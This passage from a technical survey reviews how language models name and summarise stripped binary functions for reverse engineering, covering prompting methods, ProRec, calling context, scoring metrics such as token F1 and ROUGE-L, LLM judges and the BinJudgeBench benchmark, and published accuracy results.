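Larger models did not consistently score higher. On stripped pseudocode, the two Code Llama models scored highest, at 0.284 and 0.283, although one has 7 billion parameters and the other 13 billion. On pseudocode with names, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5. Jin and colleagues read GPT-4's answers and found that they often described implementation details that the comment left out. For a function that clears a file's buffer of pushed-back characters, GPT-4 described a flag check and a repositioning of the file pointer and scored 0.375. GPT-3.5 said that the function clears the buffer while keeping the current position, and scored 0.647.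 These models all date from 2023, so the ranking is out of date, but extra detail could still lower the score of any model whose answers are longer than the comments.

Later researchers have mostly chosen their input for practical reasons. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) uses pseudocode because analysts of obfuscated malware work mainly from it, and because it makes control flow, function boundaries and variables explicit. This argument is reasonable, but it does not rest on a new comparison of pseudocode with assembly. Both forms remain in use in the related task of decompilation with language models. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) describes one family of methods that starts from assembly and another that starts from a conventional decompiler's pseudocode. *C-ing Clearly* trains models to explain assembly directly, using the C source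 to help during training.

Models still struggle with intermediate code, even when it comes straight from a compiler rather than a stripped binary. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations in Compilers?* (2025), GPT-4 had to turn such code back into source. The original searched for a value and increased a counter when it was absent, but GPT-4's version increased the counter when characters matched. In a second example, Code Llama described a function as taking a list of numbers and a threshold, when it takes one number and returns its decimal part.

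A system can also use several forms at once. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *CP-BCS*, trained a summariser that takes in a function's assembly, control-flow graph and pseudocode. In their graph, each instruction is a separate node and information passes along the links in both directions, so an instruction's representation reflects what runs before and after it. For each word, the part of the model that writes the summary consults the pseudocode, the assembly and the graph in turn.

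The pseudocode first goes through CodeT5, a source-code model that the researchers fine-tuned to restore names. Each training pair held pseudocode for the same function from stripped and unstripped copies of a program. In one pair, two unnamed calls in the stripped version correspond to `gss_mech_put` and `kfree`, which frees memory in the Linux kernel. The researchers were trying to recover the names whose loss hurt results so much in Jin and colleagues' test. But the restored names are guesses, and the summariser receives them in the same form as names that survived stripping.

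### A name, a sentence or an explanation

Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed early on, in *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?*, that a model's answer depends heavily on the question. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code. One of their programs waits for a network message containing a directory path, then deletes the files in that directory. When given the source code and asked for the program's purpose, Codex answered that it was a server that can delete files in a directory. It still recognised the deletion after the researchers replaced the program's own names with random letters.

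Codex had more trouble with decompiled code. It answered that the purpose was "To create a backdoor on the victim's machine", both before and after stripping, which the researchers marked as wrong. But when they asked whether any of the stripped functions would delete files, Codex identified the right one, `FUN_001012c9`. A second program contained a PID controller, a standard algorithm that keeps industrial equipment at a set value. When asked an open question about the stripped version, Codex answered that it printed the values of a cubic polynomial. When asked whether the code implemented a PID controller, true or false, it answered true, and it correctly rejected the opposite statement.

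These small successes didn't hold up in the main true/false quiz, which covered source, decompiled and stripped versions of the programs. Codex answered 25,048 of 50,400 questions correctly (49.7%), about what guessing would achieve. For some questions it gave the same answer to a statement and to its negation. On questions about real malware it got 47.1% right. Pearce and colleagues concluded that such models weren't ready for reverse engineering without further training. Narrow questions also require the analyst to already suspect what a function does, so someone facing hundreds of unlabelled functions needs to ask an open question instead.

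Researchers disagree about whether the model should answer with a name or a sentence. Ye and colleagues think names are too cryptic, and give the example of `gss_del_sec_context`, whose three abbreviations a reader must decode. They prefer the developer's sentence, "free all resources associated with context_handle". Su, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Source Code Foundation Models are Transferable Binary Analysis Knowledge Bases* that summaries of hundreds of functions would still leave an analyst with a huge amount to read, whereas the analyst could quickly scan a list of names and pick out the suspicious ones. Names suit the first scan that Votipka and colleagues observed, and sentences suit the closer reading that follows.

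Jin and colleagues tested the wording of the request. They had GPT-4 generate 320 prompts and tried each on the same 1,000 functions. The best prompt, which scored 0.3723, told the model to imagine that it was a skilled reverse engineer, analyse the function thoroughly, explain it and then summarise it. The role-play seems to have added almost nothing, since the plain request "Please explain the purpose and functionality of the code" came second with 0.3719. The fortieth prompt scored 0.3296, and the bottom four of the forty that the paper prints all ask for a single sentence. The one-sentence requests may have scored lower because some of the reference comments run to several sentences, so their scores don't show that shorter labels are less accurate.

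The researchers also tried two common additions to the prompt. Adding two worked examples, each a function with its comment, raised the average from 0.282 to 0.312 but lengthened the typical prompt from 244 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,763. The examples may have helped partly by showing the model how developers word their comments. Asking the model to reason step by step, then returning that reasoning to it and asking for a summary, lowered the average slightly to 0.271.

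Su and colleagues also ask for an explanation before the summary, but in a single answer. Their prompt casts the model as an experienced reverse engineer and warns that the decompiled function is hard for people to read. It then requests:

- a brief step-by-step description of what the code does;
- a summary that would help a person understand the original source;
- a statement of general purpose, which has to begin "The purpose of the function seems to".

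A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a step-by-step description can inform the summary that follows. Su and colleagues didn't test their summary prompt without the description, so the description's effect is unknown. For names, the model is told in a shorter prompt that the function has a generic name in the style of `sub_xxx` and is asked for a more understandable one.

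For `count_commas`, the name request would probably produce something like `count_commas` or `count_char`. A one-sentence request might produce "Counts the commas in a string". With the longer prompt, the model would first describe the loop, the comparison with 0x2C and the returned counter, and an analyst could check each step against the pseudocode. The last item is riskier because the model must state a purpose, and the function contains no evidence of one. The answer "seems to be to count the fields in a CSV row" would still satisfy the format. An analyst couldn't treat "seems" as a sign of doubt, because the prompt puts it into every answer, including those that the code fully supports.

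### Adding code that resembles the lost source

Su and colleagues believe that large models often have the knowledge to recognise a stripped function but need a cue to use it. Their system, ProRec, generates cues in the form of short source-code functions with readable names. Each is a possible version of the original, and ProRec adds several of them to the prompt alongside the pseudocode.

ProRec starts from the assembly. CodeArt, a model trained on binary code, takes the instructions and a graph of their dependencies and produces an embedding for each instruction. A small network converts these embeddings into the kind Code Llama takes as input, and Code Llama then writes C. Su and colleagues trained this chain on pairs of binary and source functions, but left Code Llama unchanged to preserve what it had learned about source code. In the largest version they adjusted 80 million parameters,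 about 0.24% of the total.

Code Llama writes many function signatures (the opening line, with the function's name and arguments), using a setting that encourages variety. Another model ranks the signatures by how well they fit the binary function and discards the poor ones. Code Llama then completes the remaining signatures into full functions, with less randomness, and five of these go into the prompt. The prompt describes them as only potentially relevant and instructs the labelling model to analyse their relevance before giving a purpose or a name.

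The researchers compared this with retrieval, which searches a collection of real source functions and adds the five closest. They tested both on 1,000 functions from GitHub projects, using models from 2023 and 2024. For names they used token F1, which measures the words shared with the original name, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Pseudocode alone | With retrieved functions | With ProRec's functions |
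|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 25.3 | 21.6 | 29.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.9 | 20.5 | 26.0 |

Retrieval helped one model and hurt another. One test function removes an item from a queue shared by several parts of a program. From the pseudocode alone, GPT-3.5 suggested the name `process_and_sync_memory_operation`. The collection held nothing like this function, so the search returned functions with a similar shape, such as one that copies large numbers, and GPT-3.5 then proposed `memory_manipulation_and_atomic_operations`. When ProRec instead generated a function called `queue_get`, GPT-3.5 correctly proposed `queue_dequeue`.

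Adding more text to the prompt did not necessarily help. When Su and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the pseudocode as readable code and used the result in place of ProRec's functions, token F1 on a sample of 100 functions rose only from 16.8 to 17.0, while ProRec reached 21.8. They also tried adding comments written by CP-BCS to GPT-3.5's input, but the summaries got worse. One rating from an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) fell from 3.6 to 3.0 out of 5, and the other fell from 3.8 to 2.8. The researchers suggest that their test programs differed too much from those CP-BCS was trained on.

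ProRec's gains were smaller for summaries and depended on the model. The judge's functionality rating rose from 3.6 to 4.2 with GPT-3.5, but only from 3.7 to 3.8 with Gemini Pro.

Su and colleagues then had 12 people rate summaries by GPT-3.5, 50 for each method. The raters held or were studying for doctorates, and had either some background in reverse engineering or experience with C, C++ or Rust. At least three of them scored each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it, and the researchers took the median. Summaries made from pseudocode alone averaged 4.29 for identifying the function's field, such as networking or graphics, and 4.22 for describing what the function does. The averages were 4.49 and 4.43 with retrieval, and 4.76 and 4.62 with ProRec.

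Both sets of ratings favour ProRec, but the participants, like Chen and colleagues' evaluators, had the source code. They also had a reference summary, so they were judging agreement with the source. The programs were also about as easy as compiled code gets, since the researchers compiled them all at O0 for a single type of processor. These raters scored even the plain prompt above 4, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.

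ProRec's guesses can help a model identify a function's general field without showing it exactly what the function does. GPT-3.5 first described a function that prepares a key for the SAFER+ cipher only as manipulating and transforming data. After ProRec generated code for a different cipher, AES, the new summary mentioned cryptographic operations and likely key expansion, but it also wrongly suggested that the function encrypts or decrypts data. For a function named `htu21d_read_temperature` in the source, ProRec led the model to the label `sensor_data_processing`. The label did not mention temperature, although the pseudocode contained the formula for converting the sensor's reading into degrees, with the constants 175.72 and 46.85.

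The same mechanism could easily mislead a model about `count_commas`. A source-code model asked to reconstruct the source of a comma-counting loop may well name the function `csv_count_fields`. The labelling model would then see a cue for CSV that came from Code Llama's training data, not from the binary. The relevance analysis is meant to limit such errors, and on 100 functions it made name recovery more consistent from run to run. Sometimes it also made the model too cautious to use helpful fragments. Su and colleagues accept this because they consider a misleading label worse than an uninformative one.

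### Callers, callees and surviving names

Some readable evidence elsewhere in the binary survives stripping. A program that uses a shared library must keep the names of the library functions it calls, because the operating system needs them to connect the two when the program starts. Codex could still find the file-deleting function after stripping because its calls to `opendir`, `readdir` and `remove` were still named. CP-BCS takes such names as input along with the assembly. If the publisher builds the library into the program instead, those names can disappear too. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes older tools, DREAM and DREAM++, that recognise the bodies of known library functions inside larger pieces of code and replace them with calls. These tools work only on bodies they can identify reliably.

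The functions that a function calls (its callees) can reveal what it does. In Ye and colleagues' example, the stripped version of `gss_del_sec_context` calls two functions with placeholder names and then sets a pointer to zero. A reader who knows that the second function is `kfree` can easily infer "free all resources". Without that name, the second call could be passing the data to almost any function. A callee therefore helps most when it already has a label, but a wrong label can cause errors in the labels of every function that calls it, directly or indirectly.

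Callers add evidence about how the program uses the function's result. SymLM, a 2022 system that predicts function names, uses callers and callees as well as the function's instructions. According to *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, this helps when the body alone doesn't reveal the function's role, but it depends on the tool recovering the calls correctly and on the model's vocabulary containing the right words. Calls through a pointer, such as the one in `gss_del_sec_context`, are hard to recover because the target may not be known until the program runs.

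More context can also make a summary worse. *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025) added the code of callers and callees to the input of models that summarise source code, and several models did worse. The paper offers two explanations that would apply to binaries too. The extra code describes how a function fits into the system, while the summary should describe what the function does. The extra code also takes up much of the input, so the model attends less to the function itself. In one example, the summary grew to include a "feature table index and rtree index table", terms from the names of callees.

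That experiment probably understates the value of context for stripped code. A source function already has a descriptive name and readable variables, so its neighbours add less. For a stripped function, a message in the caller may be the only text that relates to the function's purpose. Adding callees did help Chen and colleagues' search system, although that system ranks functions and doesn't write labels.

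For `count_commas`, the useful context is the "malformed CSV row" message in its caller. But if the caller is several hundred lines long and also opens files and reports errors, a model given all of it might describe the caller instead of `count_commas`. If any of the caller's variable names had survived, the model might also infer from them that `count_commas` counts fields, repeating the programmer's mistake about quotation marks.

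*BinXSight* notes that functions can depend on each other in ways other than calls. For instance, two functions might read and write the same stored value without either calling the other. A binary can contain tens of thousands of functions, too many to include in every prompt, and a fixed rule such as "up to five callees" will sometimes leave out the one function that matters. Some newer systems use agents, which are models that call tools over many steps, to fetch the context they need.

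## How a label is scored

To find out whether a better decompiler or extra context improves labels, researchers have to score each label, which is difficult because a function rarely has only one good name. `count_commas`, `num_commas` and `tally_delimiters` would all help an analyst who otherwise sees only `sub_401C40`. Programmers also abbreviate and join words in their own ways. *Enhancing Function Name Prediction using Votes-Based Name Tokenization and Multi-Task Learning* (2024) gives `qualdev` and `incpos` as examples, and notes that the same meaning can therefore appear in many forms.

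The reference label can also contain facts that the binary lacks, such as the CSV format mentioned in the comment on `count_commas`. A scoring method that handles varied wording well may still give a lower score to an answer that states only what the code supports.

### Counting shared words

For names, the usual score is token F1. A program splits the proposed name and the original into lowercase words, ignores their order and counts the words they share. Su and colleagues define the score for one function as follows:

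precision = shared words ÷ words in the proposed name

recall = shared words ÷ words in the original name

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model generates the name `count_char_occurrences` for a function originally called `count_commas`. The two names share only the word "count", so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. The name `tally_delimiters` also fits the function, but it scores 0 because it shares no word with the original.

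Real names cause the same trouble. *In Nomine Function* (2019) describes a model that proposed "scan dir" for a function that finds all the files in a directory. The original name was `find_files`, so this sensible answer would score 0. Another original name in that paper, `get_home_enviroment`, is misspelled, and a model that proposed the correct spelling would score only 0.67. The score also depends on how the program splits names into words. For `get_username`, the model's answer "get user name" scores 0.4 if the program splits the original only at the underscore, and 1 if it also splits "username" into two words.

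Koller and Schmidt describe token F1 as a lower bound on how much meaning a model has recovered, because an apt name can score zero. But a wrong name can also score well. If the true name is `count_commas`, `count_errors` would score 0.5, more than the more apt `count_char_occurrences`. Koller and Schmidt also report exact matches, ignoring capitals and separators, and the score of the best name in a shortlist. They treat the shortlist score as an upper limit because it assumes that the analyst always picks the best candidate.

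Two papers can also average the same results differently. Su and colleagues calculate F1 for each function and take the mean. *BLens* (2024) adds up the words across all functions before it calculates precision and recall, so that every word counts equally. Suppose a test has two functions, and the model gets all four words of one name right but proposes a single wrong word for the other, a two-word name. The first method gives an F1 of 0.50 and the second gives 0.73.

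Summaries need a score that takes some account of word order. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced ROUGE-L for summaries of ordinary documents. The shared words must be in the same order, but other words may come between them. If the longest shared sequence has *L* words, the reference has *m* and the generated summary has *n*, then:

*R* = *L* ÷ *m*

*P* = *L* ÷ *n*

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × *R* × *P* ÷ (*R* + β² × *P*)

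β sets how much recall (*R*) counts compared with precision (*P*). When β is 1, they count equally and the formula simplifies to 2*L* ÷ (*m* + *n*). Lin mentions a series of summarisation contests that used a very large β, so only recall mattered and summaries were not penalised for being too long.

With "Counts the separators in a CSV row" as the reference and β set to 1, "Counts the commas in a string" scores 8/13, or 0.62, because it shares the sequence "counts the in a". "Returns the number of commas in a string" means the same as that label but scores 0.40. "Deletes the separators in a CSV row" is wrong but scores 0.86, because six of its seven words match. *MALSIGHT* (2024) cites earlier research on this weakness, in which summaries with similar structures can get high scores even when their meanings differ.

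One remedy is to use more than one reference. *In Nomine Function* proposes a dataset with several acceptable names for each function. `tally_delimiters` would then get full marks if it were one of them. For summaries, Lin's method already allows several references by comparing the text with each one and keeping the highest score. But people would have to write all those references, and most functions don't have even one good summary.

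### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Jin and colleagues scored summaries by the similarity of their embeddings because exact matching of words doesn't capture meaning well. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. For embeddings *a* and *b*, this is

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. If the embeddings were just (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. "Tally" and "count" occur in similar contexts, so a good embedding model should place them close together. Koller and Schmidt rescored function names with embeddings for this reason.

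The similarity score for two texts depends on the embedding model, and a score of 0.47 doesn't mean that a summary is 47% correct. Opposites such as "encrypts the buffer" and "decrypts the buffer" may also score as similar, since people write about encryption and decryption in much the same terms.

*BinXSight* compared several scores with human ratings on two existing sets of code summaries, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the summaries in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On the first set, OpenAI's embedding model reached 0.867 and ROUGE-L reached 0.800. On the second, they were almost level, at 0.765 and 0.758, so the advantage of embeddings depends on the data. BLEU fell to −0.272 on the second set.

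A high correlation may also show only that a score measures closeness to the reference, not accuracy. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), which supplied one of the two sets, experts rated each summary's similarity to the reference separately from its accuracy, completeness and conciseness. For `count_commas`, the label "Counts the fields in a CSV row" would probably have an embedding closer to the CSV reference than "Counts the commas in a string" would, even though the second label is more accurate.

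### Asking a language model for a grade

An LLM judge can check a label against the code. Su and colleagues gave GPT-4 a function's pseudocode, its source code, a reference summary and the summary to grade. The judge used the same two scales as the study's human raters, one for the function's field and one for what the function does. The instructions assign 3 to a summary that only repeats low-level operations and 1 or 2 to one that describes the wrong behaviour. A misleading label should therefore always score below an uninformative one, a distinction that token F1 and ROUGE-L don't make.

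The researchers then compared the judge's grades with those of the 12 people in their study. When grading descriptions of what the function does, the judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with people. Among conventional scores, chrF, which compares short runs of characters, had the highest correlation, at 0.48. ROUGE-L reached 0.40 and BLEU 0.21. For the function's field, chrF nearly matched the judge, at 0.56 against 0.58. A summary's vocabulary may be enough to identify the field, but a person or model has to read the code to check the behaviour.

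An analyst of malware or closed-source firmware has neither source code nor a reference summary. In *Beyond Text Matching*, Shang and colleagues tested whether a judge can score a label using only the pseudocode. For this test they built BinJudgeBench (2026), a collection of model outputs graded by human experts.

The researchers compiled 51 GNU projects for six processor architectures at four optimisation levels, stripped the binaries and decompiled them with IDA Pro. This produced 346,596 functions. For each function, eight models wrote a name and eight wrote a summary. Eight models also rewrote pseudocode to make it more readable. For each task, the researchers drew 385 outputs at random and added 26 to cover every combination of model, architecture and optimisation level, for a total of 411.

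Shang and colleagues used six models for all three tasks: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Qwen3-Coder-30B, CodeLlama-34B and ReCopilot, a model with further training on binary code. They also used SymLM and HexT5 to propose names, and BinT5 and CP-BCS to write summaries. Several of these models were old by 2026, with SymLM dating from 2022 and HexT5, BinT5, CP-BCS and CodeLlama from 2023. Shang and colleagues wanted outputs that varied in quality and style rather than the best possible labels.

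Three of the paper's authors, each with more than three years' experience of reverse engineering, graded the outputs from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Each grade reflected whether the output was correct and whether it would save an analyst effort. The grade for a name also reflected how natural and distinctive it was, and the grade for a summary reflected how well it covered the key operations without describing every line. A name that was basically right but too broad would get a 3.

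The names averaged 2.42, between "poor" and "acceptable" on the researchers' scale, and the summaries averaged 2.81. These averages cover a mix of models, so they are a poor guide to what a current model can do. They also don't prove that summaries are more accurate than names, because the two tasks used different criteria and two of the eight models changed between them.

The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 for names and 0.71 for summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. At least two experts gave grades that differed by two points or more on 73 names and 105 summaries (about a quarter of the summaries). They discussed those cases and agreed on a grade for each. For the rest, they took the most common of the three grades.

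Like Su and colleagues' raters, the experts could look at the source code, and under the guidelines they had to assess whether an output came closer to it. If a judge without the source gave `count_csv_separators` a lower grade than the experts did, the benchmark would count this as the judge's error, even if the judge had good reason for the grade.

### How closely the judges matched the experts

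Shang and colleagues had nine models grade the outputs and compared those grades with the experts' grades. They did the same for conventional scores, which compare each output with text from the source code, such as the original name or a developer's comment. Averaged over the three tasks and three correlation measures, the models' grades had a 63.20% correlation with the experts' grades, compared with 35.04% for the conventional scores.

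The table gives the results for names and summaries on one of those measures, Kendall's τ, which is 100% when the score ranks every pair of outputs in the same order as the experts do.

| Scoring method | Names | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 48.51% | not used |
| BLEU | 31.58% | 26.89% |
| ROUGE-L | 48.29% | 31.12% |
| METEOR | 49.97% | 27.89% |
| SentenceBERT (embeddings) | 43.86% | 41.67% |
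| Average of conventional scores | 37.12% | 27.76% |
| Phi-4 as judge | 48.64% | 56.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 69.02% | 68.09% |
| Average of LLM judges | 61.61% | 62.79% |

Counting shared words worked fairly well for names, where METEOR did slightly better than the small model Phi-4. The language-model judges had a larger advantage on summaries, which people can word in many more ways. Embeddings were the best conventional method for summaries, but they trailed Gemini by 26 points.

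The averages favor the judges somewhat. The researchers tried each judge with three kinds of prompt and three temperatures (settings for how random its answers are), and these figures come from each judge's best overall combination on the same outputs. The conventional average also includes CodeBLEU, a score designed for program code, which reached only 13.08% on names. But the best judge beat the best conventional score by 19 points on names, so these choices can't explain the whole gap.

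Asking a judge to reason step by step often made it worse. With low randomness, Gemini's τ for names was 69.02% when the prompt included one example of each grade and 57.23% when it asked for reasoning. For Codestral, a weaker judge, asking for reasoning raised τ from 45.44% to 55.28%. Price was a poor guide to quality. With a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 21 times as much as Gemini, but their average correlations across tasks were almost the same.

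### Choosing a judge for each function

Nine models, three prompts and three temperatures make 81 configurations, and none was best for every output. Shang and colleagues therefore built BinJudge, a small system that chooses a configuration for each function. UniXcoder, an existing code model, turns the pseudocode into an embedding. BinJudge adds a second list of numbers that represents the task, and a small neural network estimates how suitable each configuration is. The configuration with the highest estimate then grades the label.

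The researchers trained the network on the experts' grades. For each output, they calculated the value of a configuration roughly as

value = −[(*s* − *h*)² + 0.1 × *c*]

where *s* is the judge's grade, *h* is the experts' grade and *c* is the cost, scaled so that the most expensive configuration is close to 1. A one-point error lowers the value by 1, while the highest possible cost lowers it by only about 0.1. Cost therefore matters mainly when two configurations are about equally accurate.

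They trained the network on four-fifths of the outputs and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times. For names, BinJudge's τ was 73.51%, against 70.33% for the best fixed configuration, and it cost about a fifteenth as much. For summaries, its τ was 72.45%, against about 68%. The gain in agreement is modest, and all the test functions came from the same 51 projects as the training functions. For somebody grading thousands of labels, the saving may be more useful than the gain in agreement.

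Shang and colleagues also calculated an upper limit by picking, for each output, the configuration whose grade came closest to the experts'. This gave 92.95% for names and 98.36% for summaries. The real room for improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because with 81 grades to choose from on a five-point scale, one will often match the experts' by luck. BinJudge also chooses a configuration using only the pseudocode and the task, not the label, so it can't send a suspicious label to a stricter judge.

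### What a judge can miss

A judge may misread a function in the same way as the labeller. This risk arose when DeepSeek-V3 graded its own reference labels, but it also exists when the judge and labeller are different models. In a general test of language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked other models' wrong answers as correct when the judges had made the same error. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company.

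Adding another judge may not make the scoring much more reliable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, a different kind of automatic grader, and the two made many of the same errors. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The paper did not test labels for binary code, but agreement between two judges is probably weak evidence there too that a score is correct.

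GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder wrote labels for BinJudgeBench and also judged them. Shang and colleagues tested whether the models favoured their own labels by calculating each model's correlation with the experts separately for its own labels and for those of other models. They found no significant difference and concluded that the models didn't prefer their own work. The test can't support that conclusion, because the correlation only measures whether the model and the experts rank labels in the same order. If GPT-4o had added a point to the grade of each of its own labels, neither their order nor the correlation would have changed. Comparing the model's average grades with the experts' would have revealed such a bonus.

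*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared LLM and human ratings of summaries of Java source code. CodeLlama 7B rated its own summaries 1.14 points higher than people did. The paper doesn't call this favouritism, because the model was a poor judge that gave nearly constant grades whoever had written the summary.

Even a good correlation leaves many individual grades wrong. If there were no ties, a τ of 69% would mean that the judge and the experts put about 85% of pairs in the same order. That may be enough to compare two labelling systems over hundreds of functions, but an analyst with a single label needs to know whether that label is right, and the correlation can't establish that.

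For 149 of the 1,233 outputs in BinJudgeBench, the judges' average grade differed from the experts' by at least two points. Of these, 70 were names and 18 were summaries. Shang and colleagues examined 100 of the 149. In 34, the pseudocode had no clues such as text strings or calls to named library functions, and in 14 the judges would have needed to see other parts of the program. In another 12, the judges gave high grades to fluent labels that the code didn't support.

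The judges' bias towards fluent answers may make them unreliable for filtering out bad labels, although the researchers describe the bias as slight and acceptable. Among outputs that the experts had graded 1 or 2, 46.7% of the judges' grades were above 3. In a sample of 100 such outputs that read well, the share was 59.0%, and most of the increase came from plausible-looking names. Rechecking only the labels that people find hard to grade would not help much, because the experts differed by two points or more on just 23 of the 149 outputs that the judges got badly wrong.

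## How accurate the labels are in tests

Most published tests score function names by token F1. The newest models in the main tests date from late 2025 and many are much older, so a model's release date matters as much as the paper's publication date.

### Sixteen general and code models

*How Far Have We Gone in Binary Code Understanding* (Shang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used 2,000 functions from 12 popular C projects, including the video tool FFmpeg, the database Redis and OpenSSL, all compiled for a single type of processor. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Shang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extended this test by compiling each of 2,000 functions in seven ways. It used all four optimisation levels for x64, the 64-bit processors in most PCs, but only the lowest level, O0, for 32-bit x86, ARM (used in most phones) and MIPS (common in routers).

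The researchers stripped the binaries and gave IDA Pro's pseudocode to 16 models released between November 2022 and January 2024. Eight were code models such as Code Llama, and eight were general models such as ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

On x64 at O0, the models' average token F1 for names was 0.21. Code Llama 34B scored highest, at 0.27, while ChatGPT scored 0.18. Three older systems built specifically to name binary functions scored lower, between 0.03 and 0.11. Shang and colleagues think these systems had overfitted to their training data. Two of them were both trained and tested on GNU projects, which share code and naming habits.

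ChatGPT's low score had a lot to do with the prompt. Adding two worked examples raised its F1 from 0.18 to 0.27, and that of another model, WizardCoder 33B, from 0.19 to 0.29. The examples probably helped mostly by showing the expected style, as in Jin and colleagues' test of summaries.

The ranking changed for summaries. ChatGPT came first on x64 with a ROUGE-L of 22.1%, compared with an average of 17.7% and 17.6% for Code Llama 34B. Shang and colleagues suggest that general models are better at writing longer text. But ChatGPT had also written the reference summaries from source code, and three experts had removed the faulty ones, so it had the same advantage as in the FoC study. The general models Mistral and Mixtral scored within about a point of ChatGPT without that advantage, so their explanation may be partly right.

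Scores for both names and summaries rose with the number of text strings and identifiers that had survived stripping, although summary scores fell somewhat on very long inputs. Name scores were lowest for functions with fewer than 400 tokens of pseudocode and highest for those with 400 to 2,000. A short function like `count_commas` is easy for a person to read, but it gives a model few words to guess its original name from.

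The researchers then fine-tuned four of the smaller models on 30,000 functions from 51 GNU projects. Fine-tuning raised the models' F1 for names by 0.06 on average, compared with about 0.03 from putting two examples in the prompt. It also raised ROUGE-L for summaries by 7.6 points, though some of that gain may come from learning how the reference summaries were worded, as it probably did for FoC's own model.

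### Two trojans and their calling context

Shang and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on malware and observed how its answers changed as it received more of the program. They began with splinter, the trojan from the FoC study. Given the pseudocode of two unnamed functions, `sub_EEB0` and `sub_E950`, ChatGPT described the operations but not their purpose. When the researchers added the calling function, `main`, which still contained a few readable names, ChatGPT correctly connected both functions with decompressing data. It also proposed suitable names, though not the original ones.

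The other program, TrojanCockroach, spreads through removable disks. Its function `getRemovableDisk` finds the letter of a recently inserted disk, which the malware then infects. ChatGPT's first answer was close but missed the most important condition. After the researchers questioned it further and led it to a call to a search function in the code, it explained that `getRemovableDisk` returns the letter of a newly added drive.

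Four of the five names ChatGPT suggested in the conversation are misleading. They describe finding a free drive letter, for instance `GetUnusedDriveLetter`, but a free letter has no disk behind it, so an analyst who trusted such a name could miss the step that selects a disk to infect. The researchers also left out the parts of ChatGPT's replies that were wrong or irrelevant. The two cases show that context can improve a label, but they don't show how often ChatGPT would label such functions correctly without help from someone who already knew the answer.

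### Models trained on binaries

Other researchers have fine-tuned models on far more than 30,000 functions. In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and Jin (2026) built a benchmark from 96 open-source C and C++ projects, covering the same four processors at all four optimisation levels. They removed duplicates and functions with fewer than ten lines of pseudocode. They then fine-tuned seven open models, released from 2023 to 2025 and each with 13 to 15 billion parameters, on 160,000 functions and tested them on 40,000 others.

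Their scoring is more lenient than plain token F1. It uses CodeWordNet, which links related programming words, so `calc_sum` can match `compute_total`. It may be too lenient. In a worked example, `get_file_name` scores 0.8 against the original `extract_trim_name`, because "get" counts as a match for "extract" and the wrong word "file" does not lower precision. The usual formula would count "file" against precision and give 0.67.

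*Beyond Classification* (Jiang, Jin and Lin, 2025) describes SymGen, a single model built on Code Llama 34B and trained in two rounds. In the first, it learns to summarise pseudocode, using summaries that Code Llama wrote from the source code. In the second, it learns to fill in function names that the researchers have blanked out. The first round raised F1 by about 6% and cut useless answers such as `FUN_876458` by 72%.

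Jiang and colleagues were also unusually careful about duplicates. They started with 2.2 million functions from 33 C projects and found that 77.9% repeated others. Many copies differed only in the addresses of the functions they called. They found such near-copies in both the training and test data of an older system, AsmDepictor, which had treated them as separate functions.

Older systems scored much lower after being retrained on the cleaned data. SymLM, which had reported an F1 of about 0.73 on its own test set, averaged 0.105. XFL, another naming system, fell from 0.68 to about 0.17. SymGen averaged 0.277. These drops are the strongest evidence in these studies that earlier high scores depended heavily on functions that were also in the training data.

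The table sets these results beside the averages from Shang and colleagues' 16 models, which had no special training.

| Processor | 16 models without fine-tuning, average at O0 | Best of REBench's seven models, O0 | The same at O3 | SymGen, O0 | SymGen, O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x64 | 0.207 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.351 | 0.397 |
| x86 (32-bit) | 0.205 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.306 | 0.349 |
| ARM | 0.207 | 0.107 | 0.126 | 0.239 | 0.280 |
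| MIPS | 0.246 | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.146 | 0.134 |

The three studies used different functions and scoring rules, so the columns can't be used to rank the methods. Their results differ on MIPS, which had the highest scores in Shang and colleagues' test and the lowest in the other two. Shang and colleagues attribute the high scores to MIPS's simple instruction set. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its conventions for passing data between functions make the code harder to understand. Neither group tested its explanation. Shang and colleagues used IDA Pro while the others used Ghidra, so the decompiler could explain some of the difference.

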